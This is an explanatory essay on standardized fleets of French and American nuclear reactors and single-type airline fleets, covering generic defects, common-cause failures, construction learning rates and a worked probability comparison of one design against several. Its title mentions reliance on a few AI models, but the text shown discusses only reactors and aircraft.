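# Fleet standardization in nuclear power and aviation, and what it implies for relying on a few AI models

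## What a standardized fleet is and how a fault can be shared

A standardized fleet is a large number of machines that share one design and run under common procedures. Examples include a country's nuclear reactors, when many are built to the same design, and the aircraft of an airline that flies only one model. Standardization saves money at the start because engineers do most of the design work once. It continues to help afterwards because other crews can apply what one crew learns while building, running or repairing a unit.

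Units that share a design can share a fault. In late 2021, EDF, the French state utility, found cracks in the pipes of one reactor. It then shut all four reactors of that model and brought forward inspections at others. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX jets had crashed within five months and killed 346 people, regulators grounded the model worldwide.

ASNR, the French nuclear safety regulator (ASN until the end of 2024), said in its report for 2025 that the similarity of French reactors gives the operator and the regulator long experience with them, but also raises the risk that a flaw in one will be present in all. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what the reactors have in common.

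### The French reactors

All French power reactors are pressurized water reactors. A steel vessel holds the uranium fuel. High-pressure water carries heat from the vessel to steam generators, where it boils a separate stream of water, and the steam drives a turbine. EDF standardized the nuclear part of the plant, called the "nuclear island". ASN's *Complementary-safety-assessments-french-nuclear-safety* describes the island as the reactor building and separate buildings for fuel, for safety and electrical equipment, for other nuclear auxiliaries and for operations. Repeating the island let EDF pool the design studies. EDF designed the water intake and other outlying structures separately for each site, since river and coastal sites have different requirements.

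EDF and its suppliers revised even the island's design as the program went on, which left France with several groups of reactors, each with its own set of plans. The French call such a group a series. ASN sorts the reactors now running into five series, and Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, has published the dates when they joined the grid. Output is in megawatts of electricity (MWe).

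| Series | Reactors running | Output of each | Joined the grid | Main changes from the series before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 4 | 900 MWe | 1977–1979 | First of the program |
| CPY | 28 | 900 MWe | 1980–1987 | New building layout; an extra cooling circuit between the containment spray and the outside water |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 MWe | 1984–1986 | Four steam generators where there had been three; a double concrete containment wall |
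| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 MWe | 1986–1993 | A different fuel building and changes to some systems |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 MWe | 1996–1999 | More compact steam generators, redesigned main pumps, a computerized control room |

The CP0 dates include those of two reactors at Fessenheim that EDF closed in 2020. The 56 reactors in the table do not include the Flamanville EPR, a 1,650 MWe reactor of newer design that EDF was still bringing up to power in 2025.

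In an older Invention & Technology article comparing France with America, a writer said that France had built "the same three plants over and over". The reactors do come in three sizes, but the phrase overstates their similarity, since the differences that ASN lists between CP0 and CPY, or between the 900 and 1,300 MWe reactors, affect systems that protect the core. The phrase fits the CPY series best. Its 28 reactors make up half the fleet by number and, on nominal ratings, about 42 percent of its output. A fault that stopped every N4 reactor would remove about 10 percent of the fleet's output.

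The changes were mostly deliberate. Designers drew up the N4 in the early 1980s, when EDF had enough operating experience to inform a new design and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had shown how badly a control room could serve its operators. Some improvements went into the existing reactors, but designers could thoroughly redesign the control room only in a new series. So a utility sometimes has to give up some standardization to make full use of what it learned from running similar reactors.

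The United States has a far more mixed fleet. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, producing about 20 percent of the country's electricity. Dozens of utilities ordered these reactors, each working with its own construction firm and architect-engineer, and many plants were custom designs. Four companies (Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox) supplied the reactors, and General Electric's differ from the others in boiling water inside the vessel. A weakness in one plant's piping layout may therefore affect only a few others, but plants with quite different layouts may still use reactors from the same maker or the same model of valve.

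### Aircraft types

Aviation law groups aircraft by design. A type certificate is a regulator's finding that a design meets the safety rules, and each aircraft built to that design gets its own airworthiness certificate once inspectors are satisfied that it conforms. A manufacturer that alters an approved design can often apply to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX fifty years later by amending the same certificate. Engines have their own type certificates. One engine model can power several types of aircraft, and an order to inspect it can cover that engine on all of them.

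A type rating is the corresponding qualification for pilots, an entry on the license that permits the holder to fly a given type. One rating covers the variants of the 737, with extra training where they differ. Type commonality is the similarity between variants that lets the same crews, parts and training serve all of them. Airlines value it highly, and manufacturers work hard to preserve it in new versions.

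Southwest Airlines, a large American carrier, had 803 aircraft at the end of 2025, all of them 737s. In its *Form 10-K*, a yearly filing for investors, the company credits the single type with simplifying scheduling, maintenance, flight operations, safety management and training. In its list of risk factors, which Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* reproduces, Southwest warns that it depends on Boeing as its sole manufacturer and that losing the use of the 737 MAX could materially harm its business. It also warns that bringing in a new manufacturer or fleet type could add significant operational complexity, which helps explain why it has not done so.

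Southwest flies only 737s, but they are not all the same model. Of its 803 aircraft, 300 are 737-8s, the MAX variant it flies, and the rest are older 737s. A fault found only in the MAX would ground those 300, while a fault in a part common to every 737 could ground the whole fleet.

### Levels of likeness

The difference between 300 and 803 comes from the level at which units are alike. Engineers usually think first of design. Units that share a design also share the assumptions behind it, which can be hard to see. ASN reports that for the 34 reactors of the CP0 and CPY series, EDF took the shape of the ground shaking they should withstand from eight recordings of five Californian earthquakes, then scaled it to local conditions. Nothing suggests that this was a mistake. But if the shape had been a poor fit for French ground, all 34 reactors would have had the same error, and comparing them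 with one another would not have revealed it.

Plants of different designs can share a fault if they use the same material or manufacturing process. Manufacturers in several countries made steam generator tubes from a nickel alloy, Inconel 600, and the tubes cracked in plants whose layouts had little in common. The N4 steam generators have tubes of a different alloy, Inconel 690. A shared supplier can also spread a fault across designs. Bad work at one forge affects everyone who bought from it in those years, whatever they were building, while sister units whose parts came from elsewhere may be unaffected.

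Copies of a program contain the same error in the same place, whereas two welds made to one drawing differ a little, and one may hold where the other cracks. Poizat's *Feedback from computerized plants* describes the control systems of the 900 MWe reactors as virtually uncomputerized, the 1,300 MWe reactors as semi-computerized and the N4 as fully computerized, so reactors had more software in common with each new series. Even the four N4 reactors never had fully identical software. EDF introduced the control room software in steps, and Civaux 2 had a later version than Civaux 1 next door. The designers also kept a panel of conventional controls in each N4 control room in case the computers failed.

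Operating practice can introduce the same fault into units that left the factory sound. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine on takeoff from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. Investigators found that the airline's mechanics had cracked the engine mounting by using a forklift to remove it and the engine together, which saved time. Inspectors then found similar damage in other DC-10s at American and at Continental, which used a similar method. United also flew DC-10s but removed the engines another way. In France one company operates every reactor, so a poor maintenance instruction could affect all of them.

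Finally, units can share a regulator, which is the easiest shared element to overlook. French law requires a safety review of each reactor every ten years. Because so many reactors are alike, EDF first reviews what all those of one size have in common. ASN ruled on the aims of that study and then on its results, which closed what it calls the generic phase. Each reactor then has its own review, which covers its condition and site. ASNR closed the generic phase for the twenty 1,300 MWe reactors in July 2025, and the individual reviews will run until 2040, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years*. This process lets experts study a hard question once and thoroughly. However, an oversight in the generic phase could affect all twenty reactors, and the individual reviews would be the main chance to catch it.

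### Generic defects, common-cause failures and precautionary shutdowns

A generic defect is a fault present in many units because they share a design, material, process, supplier or procedure. It may exist for years without causing a failure. In May 1998 a pipe leaked at Civaux 1, an N4 reactor, in the system that cools the core after shutdown. EDF then reworked the same system at the two N4 reactors at Chooz, because the weakness was in the layout. Since any flaw in the French fleet may be generic, ASN demanded that EDF determine quickly and rigorously whether a newly found flaw is.

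In a common-cause failure, several components or units actually fail from the same cause within a short time. Reactor designers worry about such failures because they rely on duplicates, and a second pump adds little protection if whatever disables the first also disables it. The cause need not be a defect in the equipment. In December 1999, a storm drove the Gironde estuary over the dikes of the Le Blayais plant and flooded rooms that held safety pumps belonging to two reactors. The pumps had no fault, and pumps from a different maker in the same rooms would have flooded too. Buying varied equipment therefore protects against some common causes but not others.

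A generic defect leads to a common-cause failure when something triggers it everywhere at once, as a date or a power surge might. Cracks and wear tend to appear in different units at different times, which gives an operator the chance to act.

A precautionary shutdown stops units that have not failed but may have a defect found elsewhere. For aircraft, this is usually called grounding. EDF shut down its N4 reactors to inspect them because it judged them the most susceptible to the cracks, although no pipe had broken in any of them. How many units have to stop depends on how well the operator or regulator can tell which ones are affected. After the Chicago crash, the US aviation regulator grounded every American DC-10 for about five weeks, including those of airlines that had never used the forklift method.

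In the short run, a precautionary shutdown can therefore reduce output more than the defect itself would have, and customers often bear the loss. This is the argument for spare margin, capacity held in reserve so that part of a fleet can stop without causing a shortage. ASN had been asking for such margin in the French electricity system since 2013, eight years before the cracks were discovered.

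### The operators and regulators

EDF operates all of France's power reactors, and ASNR oversees them for the state. ASNR was formed on 1 January 2025 under a May 2024 law that merged ASN with IRSN, ASN's technical adviser. It has more than 2,000 staff (ASNR, 2025). Documents and decisions from before the merger carry ASN's name.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States. Its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* restates the principle that the license holder has primary responsibility for safety. The NRC therefore has to deal with many separate companies when a fault may affect them all. One of its tools is the generic letter, which asks a whole class of licensees to act on a shared safety matter or answer questions about it.

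The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies them in the EU. Each takes the lead on its own manufacturers, the FAA on Boeing and EASA on Airbus, and decides for itself whether to accept the other's findings. Both can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying every aircraft or engine of a stated type.

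## What is learned by building and running the same design many times

The main argument for a standardized fleet is shared learning, which means using experience from one unit to build, run or repair others better. The best evidence of how much learning takes place comes from construction costs. The evidence on operation is weaker, and it is weakest on safety because serious accidents are rare.

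The idea that repetition lowers cost comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the labor needed to make an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time a factory doubled its total output. Economists still use his relation:

ln(Y) = α + β ln(E)

Here Y is the cost of a unit, E is the number of units completed so far, and β is negative if costs fall with experience. The learning rate, 1 − 2^β, is the saving from each doubling of experience. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022) gives the example of β = −0.32, which yields a saving of 20 percent per doubling. It also cites a survey of energy technologies with average learning rates of 23 percent for solar panels, 15 percent for gas turbines and 12 percent for wind turbines. The results of the survey's four nuclear studies ranged from a saving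 of 5.8 percent per doubling to an increase of 38 percent. The latter was an estimate for France, which many people regard as the model of standardization.

### Repeating a reactor

*Nuclear reactors’ construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) compares the costs of French and US reactors completed between 1966 and 2002. It uses overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. Of its 128 observations, 29 are French. EDF built its reactors in pairs and the French figures give one cost per pair, so each pair counts as one observation.

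Cost and construction time affect each other. A late project costs more, but a utility in a hurry may also spend more in order to finish sooner. The two economists therefore estimated two equations together:

ln(cost) = α₀ + α₁ ln(construction time) + effects of size, experience, input prices and other factors

ln(construction time) = β₀ + β₁ ln(expected demand) + effects of size, experience and other factors

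The economists include expected growth in electricity demand only in the equation for construction time. This growth gives a utility a reason to build faster, and the economists assume that it affects the cost of building a reactor only through construction time. If that assumption holds, they can separate the effect of delay on cost from the effect of spending on delay.

The economists divided experience into four kinds, according to whether earlier reactors were of the same model and whether the same architect-engineer had built them. The architect-engineer is the firm that manages construction and coordinates the contractors. EDF always did this itself, while in the United States about 20 firms did it for different utilities. Experience with the same model and the same architect-engineer lowered cost, while the other three kinds had no detectable effect on it. Experience with other models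 was associated with longer construction times. When the economists counted all of a firm's reactors together, or all reactors of one model regardless of who built them, the saving was no longer statistically significant.

They also measured how alike the reactors under construction in a country were at any one time, using a concentration index that economists usually apply to market shares. They squared each model's share of those reactors and added the squares. A country building only one model scores 1, and a country building five models in equal numbers scores 0.2. The average was 0.47 for French reactors and 0.15 for American ones.

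A higher score had no clear direct effect on cost, but it shortened construction. Moving from the American average to the French would cut construction time by an estimated 9 to 14 percent in a larger sample covering six countries, and by about a sixth in the original sample. The size of the savings is less certain. In the main version of the model, a 1 percent longer construction time raises cost by 1.9 percent, so cutting construction time by a sixth would save 30 percent of the cost. In a version that adds a measure of nuclear patents, the figure is 1.1 percent and only weakly significant, and the same cut would save 18 percent.

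Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel conclude that the second unit of a model costs 12.4 percent less than the first if the same firm builds it, but their estimate implies a saving of about 8 percent. They add the direct effect of experience (−0.142) to its small effect through construction time (1.933 × 0.009) and get an elasticity of −0.124, which means that 1 percent more experience lowers cost by 0.124 percent. They seem to have treated the second reactor as 100 percent more experience and multiplied by 100, which is a poor approximation for so large a change. Their 2014 slides, *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, label experience as a logarithm, so doubling it multiplies cost by 2^−0.124, or 0.918. Benson reads Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's paper as implying a saving of 10 percent.

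The cost difference between the two rates grows as more reactors are built. At 8 percent per doubling of the number built, the eighth reactor costs about 23 percent less than the first, while at 12.4 percent it would cost 33 percent less. Even the higher rate is about half of what the survey found for solar panels.

### The dispute over French costs

The costs of individual French reactors were not public until 2012. Arnulf Grubler, an energy researcher, estimated them from EDF's yearly investment totals, the dates of each project and a typical pattern of construction spending. In *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, Grubler (2012) estimated that cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of 2.5, even excluding the last four reactors. He had earlier called this negative learning, meaning that reactors became more expensive as EDF gained experience.

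The Cour des Comptes, France's national audit office, then published the actual costs of all 58 reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) compared them with Grubler's estimates, which were close for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. Cost per kilowatt had risen by an average of 3.8 percent a year, while his estimates implied 9 percent.

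The table compares the two by series. CP1 and CP2 are the two batches of the CPY series. The audit figures are simple averages of the pair costs that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque list.

| Series | Reactors built | Average construction time (months) | Grubler's estimate (1998 francs per kW) | Audit office (2010 euros per kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 63 | 4,900 | 870 |
| CP1 | 18 | 65 | 5,500 | 1,070 |
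| CP2 | 10 | 67 | 6,500 | 1,120 |
| P4 | 8 | 78 | 6,900 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 12 | 90 | 8,400 | 1,220 |
| N4 | 4 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 | 1,440 |

Grubler's cost figures more than double between the CP0 and N4 series, while the audit figures rise by about 65 percent. Grubler singled out Civaux 2, one of the last two reactors, as extremely disappointing on cost, but in the audit data the Civaux pair cost about a quarter less than the other N4 pair, at Chooz.

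However, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque chose a comparison favorable to France. They say that cost rose by a factor of 1.5 between the first and last units, which is true of Fessenheim and Civaux. If they had ended with Chooz, which EDF finished two years before Civaux, the factor would have been almost 2. In the 2013 paper with Berthélemy, which uses extra EDF data on engineering costs, French costs more than doubled. American costs rose far more, roughly fourteenfold in the same paper, from €600 per kilowatt at Turkey Point 3 in 1972 to €8,500 at Shoreham in 1989.

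Costs generally rose from one series to the next, apart from a small fall between P4 and P'4, but there are signs of learning within some series. The first P4 pair, at Paluel, cost €1,531 per kilowatt, and the three later pairs averaged 22 percent less. The later P'4 pairs averaged 12 percent less than the first, and the second N4 pair cost 23 percent less than the first. But the last P4 and P'4 pairs cost more than the average of the middle pairs in their series, so this looks more like a one-time extra cost for a new design than a steady learning curve. The 900 MWe reactors don't show this pattern. The Fessenheim pair was the first and cheapest of its series, and the CP1 pairs ranged from €822 to €1,247 per kilowatt in no clear order.

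Escobar Rangel and Lévêque looked for a steady learning curve, but the French data made it hard to find one. EDF built larger reactors as it gained experience, and the larger ones took longer to build. Size, experience and construction time therefore rose together, and an ordinary regression could not separate their effects. The economists then used principal component regression, which replaces the original variables with a few blends of them, and estimated that each extra reactor of the same type lowered cost by about 0.6 percent. But they kept only two blends for seven variables, so the method could not measure the seven effects independently. The ordinary regression also gave an estimate of 0.6 percent, with a margin of error that easily included zero.

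Estimates of how reactor size affects cost depend heavily on the sample and the method. *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) reports that a reactor 1 percent larger costs 1.31 percent more. In their 2013 study of France and the United States together, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that a reactor 10 percent larger costs about 5 percent less per megawatt.

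Grubler's explanation of the rise in cost is partly compatible with learning, because he thinks EDF gave up some of the benefit when it changed the designs. EDF wanted larger units, French manufacturers wanted more French components, and the CEA, the state nuclear research body, wanted technological leadership. Grubler considers safety a minor cause. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with better safety indicators cost more, and they count safety among the causes. Their finding does not settle the matter, because newer reactors also differed in many other ways. If Grubler is right, the rise in cost reflects EDF's departure from standard designs more than a failure of standardization itself.

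### One utility, one builder and a state plan

France had other advantages besides similar reactors. EDF was the only customer and managed construction itself, Framatome was the only reactor supplier, the state backed the program, and local opponents had little power to delay it. EDF also placed very large orders, including 16 reactors in 1974 alone, according to the magazine Works in Progress, and the number in operation rose from 15 to 55 during the 1980s. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF at the time, attributed the program's success to its size and EDF's own management of construction as well as to standardization.

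The American data help isolate one of these reasons. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that reactors cost about 23 percent less when the utility acted as its own architect-engineer, which is as much as their model implies a builder would save between the first and eighth units of one design. A utility that manages the work itself has a reason to control costs, whereas many outside contractors in the US passed their costs on to the utility and earned a fee on top.

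Changing rules also raised American costs. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* describes a study by Eash-Gates and colleagues that traced 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and design review. Some of this came from design changes that the NRC required during construction. A builder cannot repeat a design if the regulator keeps changing the requirements, so some of the apparent benefit of standardization may come from stable rules.

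Comparing more countries further weakens the simple story. In the six-country sample, Britain had the highest average concentration, 0.86, yet its reactors took 8.6 years to build. Japan scored lower than France, 0.34 against 0.47, but built its reactors in about 4 years on average, while France took more than 6. South Korea scored 0.67 and took about 5 years. In the study's regression, concentration does shorten construction, but only after allowing for lasting differences between countries, which are large.

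Benson tested a political explanation with data on reactors worldwide and found that construction took longer in countries where regional and local governments had more power. An increase of one standard deviation in decentralization was associated with a 9.5 percent longer construction time, or about eight months for a typical large reactor. But the association disappeared when he compared only reactors of the same model. Differences in design may have caused it, or the test may have been too weak, since many models exist in only one country or a few similar ones. The same difficulty in separating design from country affects any attempt to credit standardization for France's record.

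Other industries suggest that the number of repetitions matters more than having a single design. Benson notes that General Electric offers 21 models of gas turbine but has installed more than 1,100 of its F-class alone. The company and its licensees built only 99 commercial boiling water reactors, spread over several product lines. Gas turbines are also largely built in factories, while equipment made off-site accounted for only about 21 percent of the base cost of a typical American pressurized water reactor in the 1980s. Much of the remaining work happens at each new site, often with new workers, which makes it harder to apply lessons from earlier plants.

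On this evidence, a reasonable estimate is that a firm repeating one model saves around 8 percent each time the number built doubles. The much larger gap between French and American costs is probably due more to who managed construction, how stable the rules were and how many reactors the builder could count on building.

### When builders stop, and when they start again

Experience can also be lost. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) attributes part of the trouble with recent Western projects to a long gap in construction, after which builders of the first new plants had to rebuild the supply chain. Ingersoll et al. likewise describe first plants as a major investment in skills that benefits later plants.

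Flamanville 3, the first EPR in France, shows how expensive that investment can be. *French Lessons*, a report by the American technology think tank ITIF, gives an original budget of €3.2 billion and a planned construction time of 54 months. The reactor has cost more than €23 billion. ITIF also says it was 17 years late, but construction took roughly 17 years in total, so the delay was about 12 years. A different builder, a partnership of Areva and Siemens, built an EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland during some of the same years, and it also ran far over budget. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's result would predict little benefit from this kind of repetition, because the two reactors had different architect-engineers even though they were the same model.

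In the United States, Georgia Power finished two AP1000 reactors at its Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024, years behind schedule. If no one builds more of them soon, much of what the crews learned will be lost when they disperse.

France's EDF has six reactors of a simplified design, the EPR2, on order and may build eight more, so that suppliers and workers can move from one to the next. ITIF warns that settling the design of so many reactors before anyone has built the first could be costly. A long series of orders gives a builder more chances to learn, but it also repeats any mistake in the original design across more reactors.

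South Korea is the usual example of a program that went well. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors, including South Korea's, while earlier studies had relied on France and the United States. The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, presents the study in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* and argues that costs fall and become stable when builders repeat a design. Benson notes that other researchers dispute this reading and the reliability of some of the data. His figures on construction time are harder to dispute, since the dates are public. East Asian reactors took 5.5 years to build on average, against 7.4 worldwide, and their times varied much less. But South Korea combined standard designs with a state monopoly, so the same question arises as with France.

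### Running reactors that are alike

The usual measure of how well a reactor runs is its capacity factor, the electricity it produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared six industrial countries, and the United States came last, with an average of 60 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. A-Plant Production Found Lacking* reported that some American reactors ran as well as the best abroad, but poor performers lowered the average.

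Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, examined why French operators learned more from experience than American ones. They found that the United States was at a sizable disadvantage because its utilities had bought several types of reactor and fewer of its sites had more than one unit. France had built very similar plants, with several at each site. Location matters as well as design because neighboring reactors can share staff and tools, and an engineer who has fixed a problem in one can walk over to the next.

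American reactors then improved without becoming more alike. According to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. capacity factors*, their median capacity factor was 60.6 percent in 1975–77 and still 61.5 percent in 1984–86, but rose to 79.1 percent in 1993–95 and 90.6 percent in 2005–07. The society counted only reactors still in service at the end of that period, but including the closed ones would have changed each median by less than one point. Nearly all of these reactors dated from the old, mixed program, so standardizing the designs cannot explain the gain.

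Competition is one likely cause of improved reactor reliability. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) studied how reliability changed as countries opened their electricity markets from the 1990s. The effects differed widely between countries, and the clearest improvements were in the United States and Canada. A company that sells power on a market loses money whenever its reactor stops, while a regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers. American operators also exchanged experience and reviewed one another's plants through industry bodies. Operators can therefore share much of what they learn about maintenance, staffing and refueling even if their reactors differ.

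After that, capacity factors do not give a fair comparison with France, because it has so much nuclear power that EDF must turn some reactors down when demand falls, which lowers their output however well they run. *French Lessons*, an article in the American policy magazine *Resources*, treats this as a drawback of the state plan, which produced more nuclear capacity than France needed to meet its constant demand. Operating cost is a better guide, and Grubler found that it stayed near 0.13 francs (in 1998 money) per kilowatt-hour from 1984 onward. He considers that good for reactors that must follow demand, but it means that France's long experience with similar reactors had not made them cheaper to run.

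### Airlines with one type

Airlines give a reason to standardize that does not depend on learning. A pilot rated for only one type of aircraft cannot fill in on another, so an airline with two types needs a separate reserve of pilots for each. If absences are random and independent, a reserve has to grow only with the square root of the number of aircraft it covers. Splitting a fleet of 800 into two types of 400 each therefore raises the total reserve by 41 percent, since 2√400 is 40 and √800 is about 28.3. The same reasoning applies to spare engines and other parts that fit only one type.

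The percentage is the same for an airline with 20 aircraft, but relative to fleet size, the extra reserve is about six times as large as it is for the airline with 800. This helps explain why a small airline has good reason to fly one type and why many large airlines can afford several. It also suggests that an airline as large as Southwest could add a second type with a modest permanent increase in reserves, although the transition might be expensive.

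Southwest attributes part of its efficiency to flying only the 737, but a company's account of its own strategy is weak evidence. For decades it also had a single cabin class, short routes and fast turnarounds at the gate, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the fleet by comparing Southwest with airlines that fly many types of aircraft. Economists have had as much trouble isolating the effect of standardization on France's reactors.

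### Learning about safety

Some safety problems, such as automatic emergency shutdowns, happen often enough to count. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque measured the number of these shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year, and French reactors averaged 0.77. They say that the latest reactors in a series did better on this measure and on unplanned losses of output, and they conclude that standardization can improve safety. Their figures support this only weakly. The correlation between the number of earlier reactors of the same type and the rate of automatic shutdowns was −0.22, and a correlation of that size across 29 pairs could easily arise by chance.

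Operators worldwide have improved on some of these measures. Benson cites studies that found lower radiation doses for workers and fewer events of the kind that can lead to accidents. As with capacity factors, these gains do not require reactors to share a design, though a shared design makes it easier to tell whether a problem at one plant matters at another.

New designs can bring safety improvements that repeating an old one cannot. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that costs rose with the number of nuclear patents, which they attribute to the safety rules that had driven much of the innovation. A country that repeats an old design may therefore save money but miss improvements such as the N4's new control room. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel leave open how fast a country should change its designs, a trade-off that Paul David and Geoffrey Rothwell modeled in 1996.

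Accidents are too rare to yield a learning curve in the same way. If an aircraft type has flown a million times without a fatal crash, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true rate of fatal crashes is below about three per million flights. A type with many aircraft in service reaches a million flights sooner, so its operators learn sooner whether it has a dangerous flaw, though they may learn it from a crash. The 737 MAX had two fatal accidents within two years of entering airline service, when hundreds were flying and pilots and regulators still knew little about how its new flight-control software behaved in an emergency.

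## The arithmetic of one design against several

A simple example shows what a country gains and loses by dividing its fleet among several designs.

Suppose the country runs 56 reactors, as in the French table, either all of one design or split among four designs with 14 units each. Over ten years, each design has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of a generic defect that stops every unit of that design. The designs are unrelated, so a defect in one does not make a defect in another more likely.

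With one design, the expected loss (the average over many such decades) is 0.05 × 56 = 2.8 units. With four designs it is 4 × 0.05 × 14, which is also 2.8. Dividing the fleet leaves the average unchanged but makes stoppages smaller and more frequent. The chance that at least one of the four designs has a defect is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent, against 5 percent for the single design. Losing half the fleet or more would take defects in at least two of the four designs, and the chance of that is

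6 × 0.05² × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percent, against 5 percent for the single design. The chance of losing all 56 units falls from 5 percent to about 1 in 160,000.

These results depend on how likely each design is to have a defect. If the chance were 1 percent, the single-design fleet would be about 17 times as likely as the divided fleet to lose half its units or more. If it were 20 percent, the chance of such a loss would be 20 percent for the single-design fleet and 18 percent for the divided fleet, which would often have two defective designs at once. Dividing a fleet therefore reduces the risk of large losses by a greater proportion when each design is fairly reliable.

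### Changing one assumption at a time

Shared learning could make the single design more reliable. Suppose experience with 56 identical units halves its defect rate to 2.5 percent. The expected loss falls to 1.4 units, half that of the divided fleet, but losing half the fleet or more is still almost twice as likely as with four designs. Learning would have to cut the defect rate by 72 percent to make the two risks equal. If defects decline the way construction costs do, by 8 percent with each doubling of units, the two doublings from 14 units to 56 would lower the defect rate only from 5 percent to 4.2. Defects may not follow the cost curve, since one discovery can lead to a repair on every unit.

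Now suppose the four designs share a part, such as a valve from one supplier, with a 1 percent chance of a fault that stops all of them. The chance of losing half the fleet or more rises from 1.4 to 2.4 percent, and the chance of losing all of it rises from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 100. Adding designs cannot bring either chance below 1 percent. With eight designs of seven units each, the shared part would raise the chance of losing half the fleet or more from 0.04 to 1.04 percent. If the single design used the same valve, its risk would rise to about 6 percent, so four designs would still be safer against large losses.

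The example also assumes that the four groups are equal in size. France's five series have 4, 28, 8, 12 and 4 reactors. If each series had an independent 5 percent chance of a defect, the chance of losing half the fleet or more would be 5 percent, the same as with one design, because the 28 CPY reactors are half the fleet. Rothwell (2024), in *Can the European nuclear power industry compete with the Chinese nuclear power*, counts the CP0 reactors as part of CPY, which would make the largest group 32 of the 56. The size of the largest group can matter more than the number of designs in protecting against large losses.

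The calculation so far counts every stopped reactor equally, but the first few do little harm if spare capacity covers them. Suppose the country has enough spare capacity to replace 14 reactors. A defect in only one of the four designs then causes no shortage. A defect in the single design leaves the country 42 reactors short, so the average shortage is 0.05 × 42 = 2.1 reactors. The divided fleet's average shortage is 0.2 reactors, about a tenth as much, although both fleets have 2.8 reactors stopped on average.

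| Fleet of 56 | Average units stopped | Chance of any stoppage | Chance of losing half or more | Average shortage with a spare margin of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One design | 2.8 | 5% | 5% | 2.1 |
| One design, learning halves the defect rate | 1.4 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.05 |
| Four designs of 14 | 2.8 | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.20 |
| Four designs of 14 with a common part | 3.3 | 19.4% | 2.4% | 0.62 |
| Five designs, sized like the French series | 2.8 | 22.6% | 5.0% | 0.79 |

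The harm may also grow faster than the shortage. Grid operators can handle a small shortage by asking a few factories to use less power, but a larger one could mean cutting off homes and hospitals. If doubling a shortage quadruples the harm, the single design does 29 times as much harm on average as the four designs.

A country with one design could hold more in reserve, but this would only make a shortage smaller, not less likely, until the reserve could replace the whole fleet. With four designs, a reserve of 14 covers any single defect. The reserve also has to differ from the units it replaces, since spare reactors of the same design would stop too. A reserve that is ample in summer may disappear on a cold winter evening, so the timing of a precautionary shutdown can matter as much as its extent.

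The example leaves out the extra cost of running four designs, which includes separate training, spare parts and safety studies. It also leaves out how long units stay shut. Engineers need only one repair method for a single design, but the same specialists may then have 56 reactors to repair. The example also assumes that a defect stops every unit of its design at once, although a regulator may let some of them keep running.

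### Backup equipment with a shared weakness

Safety engineers face a similar problem inside a single plant, where a common-cause failure can disable both a pump and its backup. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, reliability researchers Rausand and Lundteigen credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the subject and say the first guideline on modeling these failures appeared in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*.

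The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's chance of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every component in the group, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. For two identical pumps, the chance that both fail is approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and 10 percent of those failures have a shared cause that stops both. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The chance that both pumps fail separately is 0.0009², or 0.00000081. The total chance that both fail is 0.00010081, or about 1 in 10,000. An engineer who treated the pumps as independent would multiply 1 in 1,000 by itself, get 1 in a million, and underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100.

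A third identical pump would barely help. If the pumps were independent, it would lower the chance of losing all of them to 1 in a billion, but here the chance stays at about 1 in 10,000 because the shared cause disables the third pump as well. Halving β would nearly halve the risk. Designers can do this by buying pumps from different makers or putting them in separate rooms. If half of the shared causes came from the pump's design and half from the room, changing the maker of one pump would lower the risk to about 1 in 20,000, which is still about 50 times the risk with two independent pumps.

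The four reactor designs with a common part fit the same model. Each design's total chance of stopping is about 6 percent, and the common part accounts for 1 percentage point of that, so β is about 17 percent.

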